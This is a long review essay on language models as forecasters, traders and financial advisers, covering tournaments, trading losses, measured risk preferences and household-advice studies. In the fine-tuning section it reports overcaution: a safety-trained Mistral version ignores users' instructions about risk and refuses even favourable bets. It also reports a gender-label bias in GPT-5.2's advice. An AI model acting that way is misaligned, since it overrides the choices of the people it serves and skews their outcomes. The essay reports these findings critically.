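With richer information, the forecasts became less smooth and stayed above the central bank's 3% target throughout, broadly in line with surveys of expectations. Forecasts above the target are plausible for a country where inflation rose from 5.6% in March to 6.1% in June. Their accuracy is still unknown because the first 24-month forecasts don't come due until early 2028.

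### Forecasting tournaments

Tournaments collect outcomes faster because they cover many unrelated events at once. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, the best-known comparison of machines with people. The people are superforecasters, who have outstanding records in earlier tournaments. ForecastBench uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

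Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters still led by 0.017 points, equal to about a year of LLM progress, and projected parity for November 2026. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026, ahead of that projection, the top AI system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41), as were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. On questions drawn from prediction markets, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median.

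The comparison is indirect because the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute adjusts statistically for the difficulty of questions that only one side answered. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that this compares improving models with a fixed human baseline. The company sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the result, but the institute also acknowledges the weakness and plans a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

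A more serious problem is that forecasters receive the current market price along with each market question. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared the forecasters with that price, using figures from 11 August. Of the 527 on the leaderboard, 442 did worse than the price, and none did better after correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. A system may therefore match superforecasters on these questions because both stay near the market price. Similarly, in a retrospective comparison in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, only one of the leading methods significantly beat a baseline that used the crowd's estimate or a historical average, without a language model.

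Metaculus, a forecasting platform, hides the human forecasts from the bots and gives both sides the same questions. From January to April 2026 it compared a team of leading bots with ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. On a scale where zero means equal performance, the bots scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. They had scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, so the gap has narrowed considerably. Nine of the ten professionals still had a higher total score than any single bot.

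On 5 September 2026, an AI won a seasonal edition of the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament open to anyone, for the first time, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang, who estimates that he spent under 150 hours on the winning bot, finished ahead of hundreds of entrants, and other AI systems came second and fifth. The questions ranged from data-centre restrictions to the price of Brent crude. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the competing firms compares such wins to exhibition results. The comparison seems fair, since the human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world and the questions all resolve within about four months.

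The winning systems also differ from an ordinary chatbot that an official might use. Cassi's, for example, splits a question into parts, searches for recent evidence and combines several models. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, each of which gives one model a news summary and a standard prompt. None of them reached the top ten in spring 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts general-purpose models about six months behind the specialised systems.

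### From probabilities to paths and returns

A tournament question might be whether inflation will exceed 3% in December. A forecaster who answers 70% gets the same Brier score whether inflation turns out to be 3.1% or 6%, but that difference matters a great deal to a central bank. A central bank also needs a forecast for each month that is consistent with the months before it. Tournament bots can do well by favoring the status quo because most things change slowly, and the standard Metaculus prompt includes an instruction to do so. A forecast of continued low inflation would have been of little use in early 2021, when inflation was about to rise sharply.

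The direct evidence on this point is thin and mixed. In Metaculus's spring tournament, the bots beat the professionals on 21 numeric questions and lost to them on 63 yes-or-no questions. Metaculus warns against reading much into samples of that size, and each numeric question covered a single quantity a few months ahead. But the result counts against any simple claim that language models can forecast only yes-or-no questions.

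Policy questions are also difficult because they are conditional. A finance ministry wants to know what unemployment will be if it raises a tax and what it will be if it doesn't. About a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The specialists Astral Codex Ten consulted believe today's systems still trail top superforecasters on conditional questions, but no published benchmark yet settles this.

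To profit from a forecast, an investor needs to know something that the price does not already reflect, and enough of it to cover trading costs. Suppose a contract pays one dollar if an event happens, the true probability is 60%, and the contract can be bought for 61 cents or sold for 59. A forecaster who says exactly 60% is perfectly accurate but loses an average of one cent on each purchase. By Dominus's count, nobody on ForecastBench has shown the kind of knowledge needed to profit, so a high rank there gives little reason to expect a profit.

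### Trading tests

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, a prediction market, for 57 days from 12 January 2026. The models could search the web and keep notes, and they traded without human approval. All six lost money, between 16.0% and 30.8%, over 2,916 trades. Trading costs contributed to the losses, because the gap between buying and selling prices was often 2 to 5 cents on contracts worth at most a dollar, and the researchers valued every holding at what it would fetch if sold immediately.

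On Polymarket, a rival exchange where they could choose among all available markets, the models lost an average of only 1.1% over four weeks. Grok 4.1 Fast made no trades, and its return of zero was the best result there.

Measured returns can depend heavily on the end date. The Kalshi account of a test version of Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% on 6 February but down 20.0% by 9 March.

Language models have done no better at trading cryptocurrencies. In the first season of Alpha Arena, which the firm Nof1 ran for just over two weeks, ending on 3 November 2025, six models started with 10,000 dollars each. According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, Qwen3 Max finished first with 12,231 dollars, DeepSeek had 10,489 and GPT-5 came last with 4,126. Together, the six models lost about 30%. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports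 a slightly larger loss for GPT-5. Qwen3 Max's gain is weak evidence of skill, because when Ross simulated random trading in *Zero alpha*, the results had a similar spread to the models' results.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers two larger samples of accounts. The first is 3,505 agents that traded their users' own cryptocurrency for 21 days in a market of twelve joke currencies. The second is a later fleet that traded from June to August 2026, mostly with simulated money. Neither group could predict price direction, and the later fleet lost money and trailed a benchmark of retail traders. All these agents traded in the same few volatile markets over a few weeks, so there were far fewer independent tests than accounts.

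Some results are favourable, though results chosen for their success don't show what an investor should expect. In *When Agents Trade* (2025), one agent reached a Sharpe ratio of 6.47 on Tesla shares over two months, ahead of holding the shares. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above a safe rate divided by its standard deviation, and a ratio above 1 over many years is very good. The 6.47 was picked from the results of several agents and assets, and if it is annualised, as is usual, its standard error over two months is about 2.5. The Hindustan Times article also mentions FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose $100,000 Kalshi portfolio grew by 6% from June, and a developer at another firm who turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history.

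A gain that beats cash may only reflect a rising market. *StockBench* (2025) therefore compared models with a buy-and-hold investor, using several months of market data from after the models' training. Most models struggled to match that investor's returns, including some that did well on written questions about finance.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, separated luck from skill more thoroughly. He used past markets, so he could repeat each test, and checked every run for look-ahead bias. In 91 runs of six models, exposure to the overall market and to common investment styles explained a median 78% of the return. The remainder, which investors call alpha, was never statistically significant. The agents' picks did no better than shares drawn at random from the same sectors, and the agents earned as much when Wang withheld the headlines they were supposedly trading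 on.

### How many outcomes a verdict needs

How much a test can establish depends on the number of separate outcomes, so hourly forecasts can make the data seem more abundant than they are. Alam and colleagues' schedule implies nearly 10,000 queries, but in the current-month test these produced forecasts for only 14 monthly inflation figures. In Zhao and colleagues' betting test, GPT-5 placed 1,423 simulated bets on American growth in a single window, and one official release settled them all.

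Fourteen months is enough to detect a very large difference. The directional errors in the real-time column correspond to 7 misses in 13 for GPT-4 Turbo and 2 in 13 for the Cleveland Fed. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large between 6% and 18% of the time, depending on how many misses fell in the same months. The sevenfold gap in squared error is much harder to attribute to chance. Smaller differences take far longer to detect. It takes about 47 independent months to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a forecaster who gets the direction right 70% of the time from a coin toss at the 5% significance level. For one who is right 60% of the time, it takes about 190 months, or 16 years.

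Twelve-month-ahead forecasts are even harder to evaluate. Annual inflation figures for consecutive months share eleven of their twelve monthly price changes, so a year of such forecasts contains little more than one independent outcome.

Tournaments do better, but showing that bots match professional forecasters takes many questions. Metaculus measured a gap of 1.25 points between the two groups on 99 questions. If that were the true gap, a tournament would need about 830 questions to have a 50% chance of detecting it. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites another prospective test, which compared forecasts with the market consensus, and whose researchers concluded that 64 markets were not enough to distinguish the two.

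Returns are the noisiest of all. An investor who beats the market by an average of 5 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 10 points, needs 16 years of results before that average is two standard errors above zero. Language models add more noise. Pairs of Wang's runs that differed only in the random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) adds that nobody can rerun a live test, because the market conditions it ran in are gone. Yet trading arenas tend to close quickly, "perhaps because they mostly lose money" (ThinkAdvisor, 2026).

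Researchers can gather outcomes faster by testing many indicators and countries at once, but a shock such as the surge of 2021 affects most of them together. They can't wait 16 years for one model, because developers replace their models far sooner than that. GPT-4 Turbo was outdated by the end of its 14 months. A central bank that wants a track record will have to build it for a procedure (the prompts, the data supplied, the checks) and find out whether the old record still applies each time it changes the model.

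## Measuring a model's attitude to risk

To measure a model's attitude to risk, a researcher has to keep the model's own forecasts from affecting its choice. In June 2026, Buchanan and Foster gave twelve models pairs of portfolios, stated the expected return and standard deviation of each, and required a one-letter answer. Because the question supplied the forecast, each choice had to come from the model's attitude to risk or from some quirk in how it handled the question.

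Each prompt offers two options, A and B, for "your annual financial portfolio", gives the expected return and standard deviation of each, and ends with "I choose Option", so that the next token should be a letter. Expected returns run from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. Seven of the models, from Alibaba, Google, Meta and Mistral, have open weights, so the researchers could read the score for each letter directly. The other five, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, run only on their developers' servers, so the researchers estimated their preferences by asking each question repeatedly and counting the letters. They also asked every question with the two options swapped, to cancel out any bias towards the first option.

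### Why scores can stand in for utilities

Economists usually describe such a choice with the logit model, which Daniel McFadden set out in 1972. The chooser attaches a value to each option, made up of a systematic part *u* and a random part *ε*, and takes the option with the highest total:

*U*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ + τ*ε*ᵢ

If the random parts follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell curve with a longer right tail), the softmax formula gives the probability that option *i* comes out on top, just as it gives the probability of a language model's next token. The logits take the place of the systematic values, and the temperature sets the amount of noise. An economist who studies people sees only their choices and has to work back to the values by assuming something about the noise. With an open-weight model she can read the values off. For two letters the formula reduces to

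log[P(A)/P(B)] = (*u*_A − *u*_B)/τ

This equivalence is exact, but it proves less than it seems to. It holds for any pair of tokens, including "3" and "4" in an inflation forecast, so a model with no stable attitude to risk would satisfy it too. The scores amount to a preference only if one utility function can account for them across hundreds of different pairs. Buchanan and Foster used this function:

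V = μ − βR, where R = σ² + μ²

Here μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in per cent, and R is the average of the squared return. A positive β means risk aversion, a β of zero means that only the expected return matters, and a negative β means risk seeking.

If a letter's logit equals κV plus a constant shared by both letters, the constant cancels and the gap between the two logits is κ(Δμ − βΔR), where Δ is the difference between A and B. A regression of the gaps on Δμ and ΔR then gives both κ and β. The scale κ measures how strongly a model responds to a difference in utility. Google's Gemma 4 has a κ of 1.48, so a one-point advantage in utility multiplies the odds of choosing a portfolio by 4.4. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has a κ of 0.039, so the same advantage raises the odds by only 4%.

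### Twelve risk-averse models

Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, and a safer one has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%. R is 1,000 for the first (30² + 10²) and 125 for the second (10² + 5²). The two are equally good when 10 − 1,000β = 5 − 125β, which gives a β of about 0.0057. A chooser prefers the safer portfolio if its β is higher than this and the riskier one if its β is lower.

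OpenAI's GPT-4o has a β of about 0.007, which gives the risky portfolio a value of 3.0 and the safe one 4.1, so it chooses the safe portfolio. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same company, has a β of about 0.004. This raises the values to 6.0 for the risky portfolio and 4.5 for the safe one, so it chooses the risky portfolio. These values are close to certainty equivalents, meaning that the risky portfolio is roughly equivalent to a sure return of 3% for GPT-4o and 6% for GPT-4o mini. On savings of $100,000, the difference between those returns is about $3,000 a year.

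| Model | β | Choice in the example | Transitivity | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0031 | Risky | 0.957 | 0.644 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.0033 | Risky | 0.983 | 0.322 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.004 | Risky | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | Risky | 1.000 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.004 | Risky | 0.987 | 0.802 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | Risky | 0.968 | 0.122 |
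| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | Risky | 1.000 | 0.763 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.005 | Risky | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 0.007 | Safe | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | Safe | 0.986 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | Safe | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | Safe | 0.994 | 0.824 |

Every β in the table is positive and statistically significant, and the highest is nearly four times the lowest. The third column gives each model's more likely choice. The estimates imply that at a temperature of 1, GPT-4o would choose the safe portfolio in about 60% of draws and GPT-4o mini would choose the risky one in about two thirds, ignoring any effect of the order of the options.

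Multiplying β by 200 gives a rough equivalent of the coefficient of risk aversion in the textbook rule. For the twelve models, this ranges from about 0.6 to 2.3, which is fairly mild risk aversion. Given a portfolio with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%, a model would choose the safer one only if its β were above 0.0167, so all twelve would choose the riskier one.

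The utility function explains 89% to 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' score gaps on the pairs that the researchers selected for estimation, but only 48% to 71% on pairs drawn at random. The estimates of β hardly changed, though. The largest change was in Ministral's, which fell from 0.0114 to 0.0100.

### Tests of consistency

A measured β means little if the choices behind it contradict one another. The models did very well on some tests of consistency. All twelve favoured a portfolio whenever it had both a higher return and a lower risk than the alternative. When the researchers improved a portfolio in small steps, from clearly worse than another to clearly better, the models' preference switched to it at some point, as it should.

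Transitivity requires that a model which prefers portfolio A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If it prefers C to A instead, a trader could charge it a small fee to swap C for B, B for A, and A for C, leaving it with the portfolio it started with and less money. Claude Haiku 4.5 satisfied transitivity in 85.7% of cases and the other models in at least 95.7%, with four at 100.0%.

The order of the options was a bigger problem. Given two identical portfolios, nine of the twelve models put more than 95% of the probability on one of the letters, on average. The bias also affected choices that should depend on a model's attitude to risk, although Buchanan and Foster argue that it has no economic consequence because either letter leads to the same portfolio. Their appendix reports that, in the open-weight models, position alone decided 14% of the choices in which a higher return came with a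 higher risk, and 42% of those in which the two portfolios were about equally good. It decided none of the 1,260 choices in which one portfolio was better on both return and risk.

None of the twelve models fully satisfied the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The researchers added a third portfolio with a lower return and higher risk than both A and B. Under this principle, the addition should not change the odds of choosing A over B. A score of 1 means the odds did not change, and a score of 0.5 means they changed by a factor of three. Scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 (a factor of about 15) to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B.

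However, this index penalizes decisive models. Llama 3.1 8B barely responds to anything on the menu, so its odds can't move much. Dividing the change in log odds by κ puts the two models on a common scale and reverses their ranking. The useless third portfolio shifts Gemma 4's comparison by the equivalent of roughly 1.8 percentage points of return, and Llama's by roughly 4.2. Either shift is large enough to reverse a close decision, so whoever draws up the menu can influence the choice without changing the serious candidates.

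For some models, β also depends on the wording of the prompt, although the title of Buchanan and Foster's study calls the models' preferences innate. They gave the open-weight models the same figures in two other forms, a compact list and a set of neutrally phrased sentences. With the compact list, β fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043 for Ministral and from 0.0091 to 0.0002 for Llama 3.1 8B, the latter being close to indifference to risk. Three open-weight models choose the safe portfolio in the example under the original wording, but each chooses the risky one under at least one of the alternatives. The other four choose the risky one under all three wordings.

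#### Gains and losses

These prompts all describe portfolios by their returns, and none asks about reducing a loss. People often treat gains and losses differently. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do too, using questions psychologists had designed for human subjects. In one scenario, the model has received $1,000 and chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. In the other, it has received $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both certain options leave it with $1,500, and both gambles leave it with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain gain but gamble on the loss, so no single degree of risk aversion describes their choices.

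The researchers asked twelve models sixteen such questions, 100 times each. On the six questions about preferences, Gemini 1.5 Pro usually gave the typical human answer to five, Claude 3 Opus to four, and GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B to three each. On the ten about beliefs, such as whether a run of heads makes tails more likely, Gemini 1.5 Pro usually gave the rational answer to all ten, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to eight each.

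Newer and larger models gave more rational answers than older and smaller ones to questions about probabilities, but less rational answers to questions about preferences. So a model that forecasts better than its predecessor may not be more consistent in its recommendations. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback explains the human-like preferences, though they did not test this. Telling the models to act as rational investors raised the share of rational answers to the preference questions by only 4.3 percentage points. All twelve models date from 2024 or earlier, so these results are only a reason to test current models with losses as well as gains.

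### Training a model to a chosen attitude

An investor with access to a model's weights can fine-tune it to change its default attitude to risk. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards two values of β, 0.0001 (almost indifferent to risk) and 0.0045. For each pair of portfolios in the training set, they calculated the log odds that a chooser with the target β would pick one over the other, then adjusted the weights to bring the model's log odds closer to that figure. Further terms in the training objective penalised shortcuts, such as always favouring the first letter.

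They then re-estimated β on pairs that were not in the training set and got 0.000087 and 0.004560. The paper states that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but given its standard errors of 0.000003 and 0.000017, both lie just outside. The misses are too small to matter in practice. The larger one shifts the comparison in the two-portfolio example by about 0.05 percentage points of return.

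The fine-tuned models also treated identical portfolios almost equally, because the training had targeted that bias directly. On the test with a useless third option, the score rose from 0.920 to 0.948 for the nearly risk-neutral version but fell to 0.800 for the more cautious one. The more cautious version also had circular preferences in 5 of 120 cases.

This is good evidence that a bank could set a model's attitude to risk for a narrow, repeated decision and check the result. It is weaker evidence about broader behaviour, because the model was trained and tested on the same kind of question, answered with a single letter. For example, a model that picks portfolios with a β of 0.0045 might still write reckless advice to a pensioner.

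### One letter or considered advice

Buchanan and Foster accept that few people would want investment advice from an adviser who had to answer with one letter before thinking. They compare the one-letter answer to fast, intuitive judgement in people, and claim only to measure a model's default before it reasons. That default matters when a program asks a model for a choice without reasoning. Whether it carries over to considered advice is an empirical question.

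They checked this themselves on a small scale by telling four of the smaller models to explain their reasoning before choosing. The table gives β with and without this instruction. It also gives the average advantage of being listed first, divided by κ to express it in percentage points of return.

| Model | β, letter only | β, with reasoning | First place worth, letter only | First place worth, with reasoning |
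|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0050 | 4.5 | 14.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0065 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0097 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0039 | 1.0 | −1.9 |

All four models stayed risk averse after reasoning, but β changed by a quarter or more in three of them and by nearly as much in Gemma 2. Llama's β crossed the 0.0057 threshold, so it would now take the risky portfolio. The letter-only β had the right sign, but it is a poor guide to what a given model will choose after reasoning.

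Reasoning did not remove the position bias. For Llama, being listed first came to have as much effect as more than 14 points of extra return, about the whole range of returns on offer. Qwen3 8B switched to favouring the second place, but it had also favoured that place on randomly drawn pairs without reasoning, so the reasoning may not have caused the switch. Results from small models instructed to explain themselves are also weak evidence about current models, whose developers have trained them to reason at length.

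### Advice to households

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) provide closer evidence on considered advice in *AI Financial Advice*, which examines the financial advice GPT-5.2 gives ordinary people. They set the model's reasoning effort to "low", which they consider close to what most ChatGPT users get, and limited its answers to 200 words. They later repeated the exercise with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's more recent GPT-5.6 Terra.

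The researchers first asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances and write requests for advice on spending and investing, and 952 of them gave usable responses. They then simulated 1,000 people from age 22 until they died or reached 90, with random pay rises, job losses and market returns. Each year, every simulated person sent the model a request written by a real respondent of similar age, income and employment, with the simulated person's figures replacing the respondent's. A second model, GPT-5 Mini, converted the written reply into dollar amounts.

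In one case, a 26-year-old earning $68,810 had $24,380 in savings. GPT-5.2 recommended an emergency fund of three to six months' expenses and regular investment of 15% to 25% of gross pay in broad index funds. GPT-5 Mini converted this advice into $17,845 of saving for the year, with $12,445 in diversified shares and $5,400 in bonds. The year's random events followed, and the person asked for advice again at 27.

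If people followed the advice faithfully, they would hold about 65% of their savings in shares on average, and the proportion would decline after the age of 45. The survey respondents held about 30% in shares, and a third of them held none. Nearly everyone in the simulation would have more than $10,000 by the age of 30. Individual shares, cryptocurrency, gold and similar assets would make up only a few per cent of the savings of those who held them.

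#### The attitude to risk behind the advice

Choukhmane and colleagues then estimated the preferences of a person who would choose such a plan unprompted. Using a standard economic model of saving over a lifetime, they found the coefficient of risk aversion and the degree of patience that made the best plan in the economic model most closely resemble the advice. The risk aversion coefficient was 5.3 for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra, and 5.1 for Gemini 3 Flash. These values are moderate for a household, but well above the rough equivalents of 0.6 to 2.3 from the one-letter choices.

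The two studies tested different language models and measured caution in different ways, so they don't show that reasoning more than doubles a model's caution. The life-cycle model counts a worker's future wages as another fairly safe asset. Someone with decades of wages ahead can take the risk of holding a lot of shares, so an adviser who recommends only 65% in shares looks cautious. The one-letter question mentions no other income.

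A second difficulty is that written advice reflects the adviser's forecasts as well as her attitude to risk. Buchanan and Foster avoided this by stating the risks in the question. In the simplest textbook case, the right share of savings to put in equities is their expected return above the safe rate, divided by the product of the variance and the coefficient of risk aversion. Suppose an adviser recommends 60% and thinks the standard deviation is 20%. Her coefficient is 2.5 if she expects equities to earn 6 percentage points more than a safe deposit, but 1.25 if she expects 3 points.

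In one version of the test, Choukhmane and colleagues replaced the respondents' requests with their own detailed prompt, which stated the expected returns on each asset. The coefficient was 4.7, not far from 5.3, so unusual beliefs about returns probably don't explain why the advice looks cautious.

The single coefficient also does not capture some odd features of the advice. GPT-5.2 recommended that people between 25 and 45 hold less in shares than the economic model implies. The economic model could match the high recommended rate of saving only by assuming that a person cares slightly more about next year's spending than about this year's. The advice often used round numbers, and 31% of the recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%. Over 98% of the recommended withdrawals in retirement were at or below 4% of savings, a popular rule of thumb. When simulated people lost their jobs,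 GPT-5.2 advised them to cut spending by about half, in line with their income, even when they had ample savings. In the economic model, people in that position draw on their savings and spend almost as much as before.

GPT-5.2's treatment of existing holdings is harder to reconcile with any fixed attitude to risk. In the economic model, a person whose tolerance for risk stays the same sells some shares after prices rise, to restore the original balance. GPT-5.2 mostly advised on where to put new savings and left existing holdings alone, so the proportion of the portfolio held in shares rose and fell almost one for one with the market. A client could end up with much more risk without anyone having recommended it. The detailed prompt did not change this, and the other two models showed the same pattern.

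### The same adviser, different clients

Models tailor the portfolios they recommend to the investor to some extent, as a good adviser does. In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues asked 32 models to recommend portfolios for 64 investor profiles, which differed in risk preferences, home country, investment experience, gender and interest in sustainability. They judged that the models could generally give suitable advice that took account of important investor characteristics. According to a summary by Choukhmane and colleagues, Rumpf and colleagues (2026) found that models were far more sensitive to a client's stated risk preference than human advisers are, but that the models' recommendations also varied considerably by chance.

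These results are reassuring for clients who know their tolerance for risk and mention it. In the survey by Choukhmane and colleagues, 40% of the requests for investment advice mentioned risk tolerance. For other clients, the model has to rely on its default or on what it can infer from the request.

Requests written by women led to an average of 2.9 percentage points less in shares over a working life than requests written by men, and to $60,000 (4.1%) less wealth at age 60. To find out why, the researchers randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to the 83% of requests that did not reveal the writer's gender. When a woman had written the request and it carried the female label, the recommended share of diversified equities was 1.5 points lower in that year. About 1.0 of those points came from what women wrote and about 0.5 from the label alone. Labels for race had no detectable effect.

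The difference that comes from women's own requests may reflect good advice, if women who ask about safe deposits want less risk. The half-point difference that comes from the label is harder to defend, because the request was otherwise the same. It is small compared with the random variation in the answers. When the researchers sent GPT-5.2 the same request five times, the recommended share of equities typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 points. But random variation tends to average out for someone who asks every year, whereas an effect of gender shifts the recommendation in the same direction each time.

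A model's attitude to risk can also depend on what the client asks for. Respondents who asked how to invest their savings mostly got diversified funds. In *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) asked several models for share recommendations every day and got undiversified portfolios, tilted towards large companies whose share prices had been rising. The models mainly picked companies with a lot of media attention, and the portfolios earned no statistically significant abnormal return.

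An undiversified portfolio carries risk that an investor could remove without lowering the expected return, so a risk-averse adviser should avoid it. The models that Buchanan and Foster tested never chose a portfolio with both higher risk and a lower expected return than an alternative, but they were given the standard deviations. A client who asks for a list of promising shares doesn't supply those figures, and may get far more risk than the model's answers to a laboratory question would suggest.

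## How training and instructions change a model's caution

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, be useful and avoid falsehoods. Little of this training concerns money, but it can change how a model invests. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) fine-tuned language models on examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers, and the models then took less financial risk. The first version of the paper, circulated in 2024, surveyed 30 models. The December 2025 version surveys 50, uses a broader set of tests and gives fine-tuning results for five models.

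### A survey of fifty models

Each model answered five kinds of question about risk, 100 times each. Two asked whether the model was risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse, and how willing it was to take risks on a scale from 0 to 10. The other three required decisions. In one, the model had $10 and could stake any part of it on a bet with a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times as much. Each dollar staked earns 15.5 cents on average, so a risk-neutral investor would stake all $10. In another, the model chose one of six gambles, ranging from a certain payoff of 28 to an even chance of 2 or 70. In the last, it divided $100 between a share index fund, with an average return of 9.08% and a standard deviation of 17.93%, and Treasury bonds, with an average return of 4.25% and a standard deviation of 1.98%.

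The models differed widely, with average self-ratings from 0.0 for Baichuan2-7B-Chat to 8.11 for Zephyr-7B-Beta. Multiplying the sums of money by 100 hardly changed the ranking of models from cautious to bold in the index-fund task (R² of 0.95), but changed it more in the bet (0.51) and the six gambles (0.45).

The 2024 survey used a bet that was equally likely to double the stake or lose it. This bet earns nothing on average, so a risk-averse investor should stake nothing, but the 30 models' average stakes ranged from $0.71 to the full $10. Some of those stakes may reflect a tendency to name a middling figure more than any preference about risk.

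Models that ranked as safer on a leaderboard from the company Enkrypt AI also tended to be more cautious. The link was weak, explaining about 9% of the variation in self-ratings and 8% in the index-fund task. Because a correlation cannot show that safety training causes caution, the researchers trained models themselves to test this.

### Training Mistral to be harmless, helpful and honest

The researchers focused on Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model whose French developer had given it few ethical constraints. The training set had 178 questions, about 60 for each of the three principles, and each question had a good and a bad answer. When a user asks how to make a bomb, for example, the good answer is a refusal. The researchers trained one version of Mistral on each principle and a fourth on all three.

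On questions outside the training set, the untuned model got 56% right for harmlessness, 50% for helpfulness and 47% for honesty. The version trained on all three principles got 100%, 95% and 100%. Each question offers two answers, so guessing would score about 50%. The low starting scores may therefore mean that the untuned model couldn't do the exercise, so they are weak evidence that it had bad values.

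The version trained on all three principles became more cautious in every task.

| Task | Untuned | All three principles |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated willingness to take risks (0 to 10) | 6.28 | 4.05 |
| Stake out of $10 | 5.65 | 1.05 |
| Stake out of $100 | 58.75 | 0 |
| Choice among six gambles (1 safest, 6 riskiest) | 4.05 | 2.00 |
| Index fund against Treasury bonds (0 to 10) | 5.84 | 3.49 |

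The last row corresponds to a fall in the allocation to shares from about 58% to 35%. Under the textbook rule for dividing savings between shares and a safe asset, this implies that the coefficient of risk aversion rises from about 2.6 to 4.3. Both values are ordinary for a household. The refusal to stake any of the $100 on a favourable bet is much more extreme.

In the 2024 version of the paper, the model trained on all three principles described itself as risk-averse in 98% of its answers, while the untuned model described itself as risk-loving in 81%. Training on only one principle mostly moved answers toward risk-neutral. The model trained only to be harmless always described itself as risk-neutral and always staked $5 of its $10. In the 2025 version, all four tuned models described themselves as risk-averse in every answer. The two versions word the question differently and name different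 Mistral models as the starting point, though they report identical ethics scores for them. Either difference could explain why the results changed.

The 2024 version also gave the models returns on shares and Treasuries from different periods. With average returns since 2000, the untuned model put 50% into the share index fund and the version trained on all three principles put in 35%. With returns from recessions only, the untuned model put in 43% and the tuned one 4%. The tuned model's answer was better in the recession case, because shares lost money on average in those recessions and even an investor indifferent to risk would have held almost none.

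### Instructions that did not reverse the shift

The caution a model gains from training would matter little if one line in the prompt could remove it. Ouyang and colleagues therefore instructed each version to be risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse before it decided how much of its $10 to stake.

| Version | Instruction: risk-loving | Instruction: risk-neutral | Instruction: risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
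| Untuned | 8.16 | 7.16 | 1.78 |
| Harmless only | 9.00 | 4.39 | 0.10 |
| All three principles | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the index-fund task, the untuned model's score ranged from 7.23 under the risk-loving instruction to 3.56 under the risk-averse one. The version trained on all three principles stayed between 3.43 and 3.92 under every instruction.

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that alignment training creates a lasting bias towards caution that instructions can't easily override, but their figures support a narrower claim. The harmless version followed its instructions, and its stakes varied more than the untuned model's. The version trained on all three principles followed none of them, and an instruction to love risk lowered its average stake from 1.05 to zero. Because it ignored instructions either to seek risk or to avoid it, this version may have lost some of its ability to follow instructions,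 which is a different fault from excessive caution. Its score on a sentiment test also fell from 70% to 17%. The researchers suggest that this may have made it more pessimistic, but the fall could also reflect general damage from the training.

### Forecasts from earnings calls

A model's caution should affect its recommendations but not its forecasts. To test whether training on ethics also changed forecasts, the researchers gave transcripts of earnings calls, in which a company's managers discuss results with analysts, to the five versions of Mistral. The calls were held by S&P 500 companies between 2015 and 2019. For each passage, the model classified the company as planning to increase capital spending substantially (scored 1), increase it (0.5), leave it unchanged (0), cut it (−0.5) or cut it substantially (−1). An answer that the passage contained no relevant information also scored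 0. The call's investment score was the average over all its passages.

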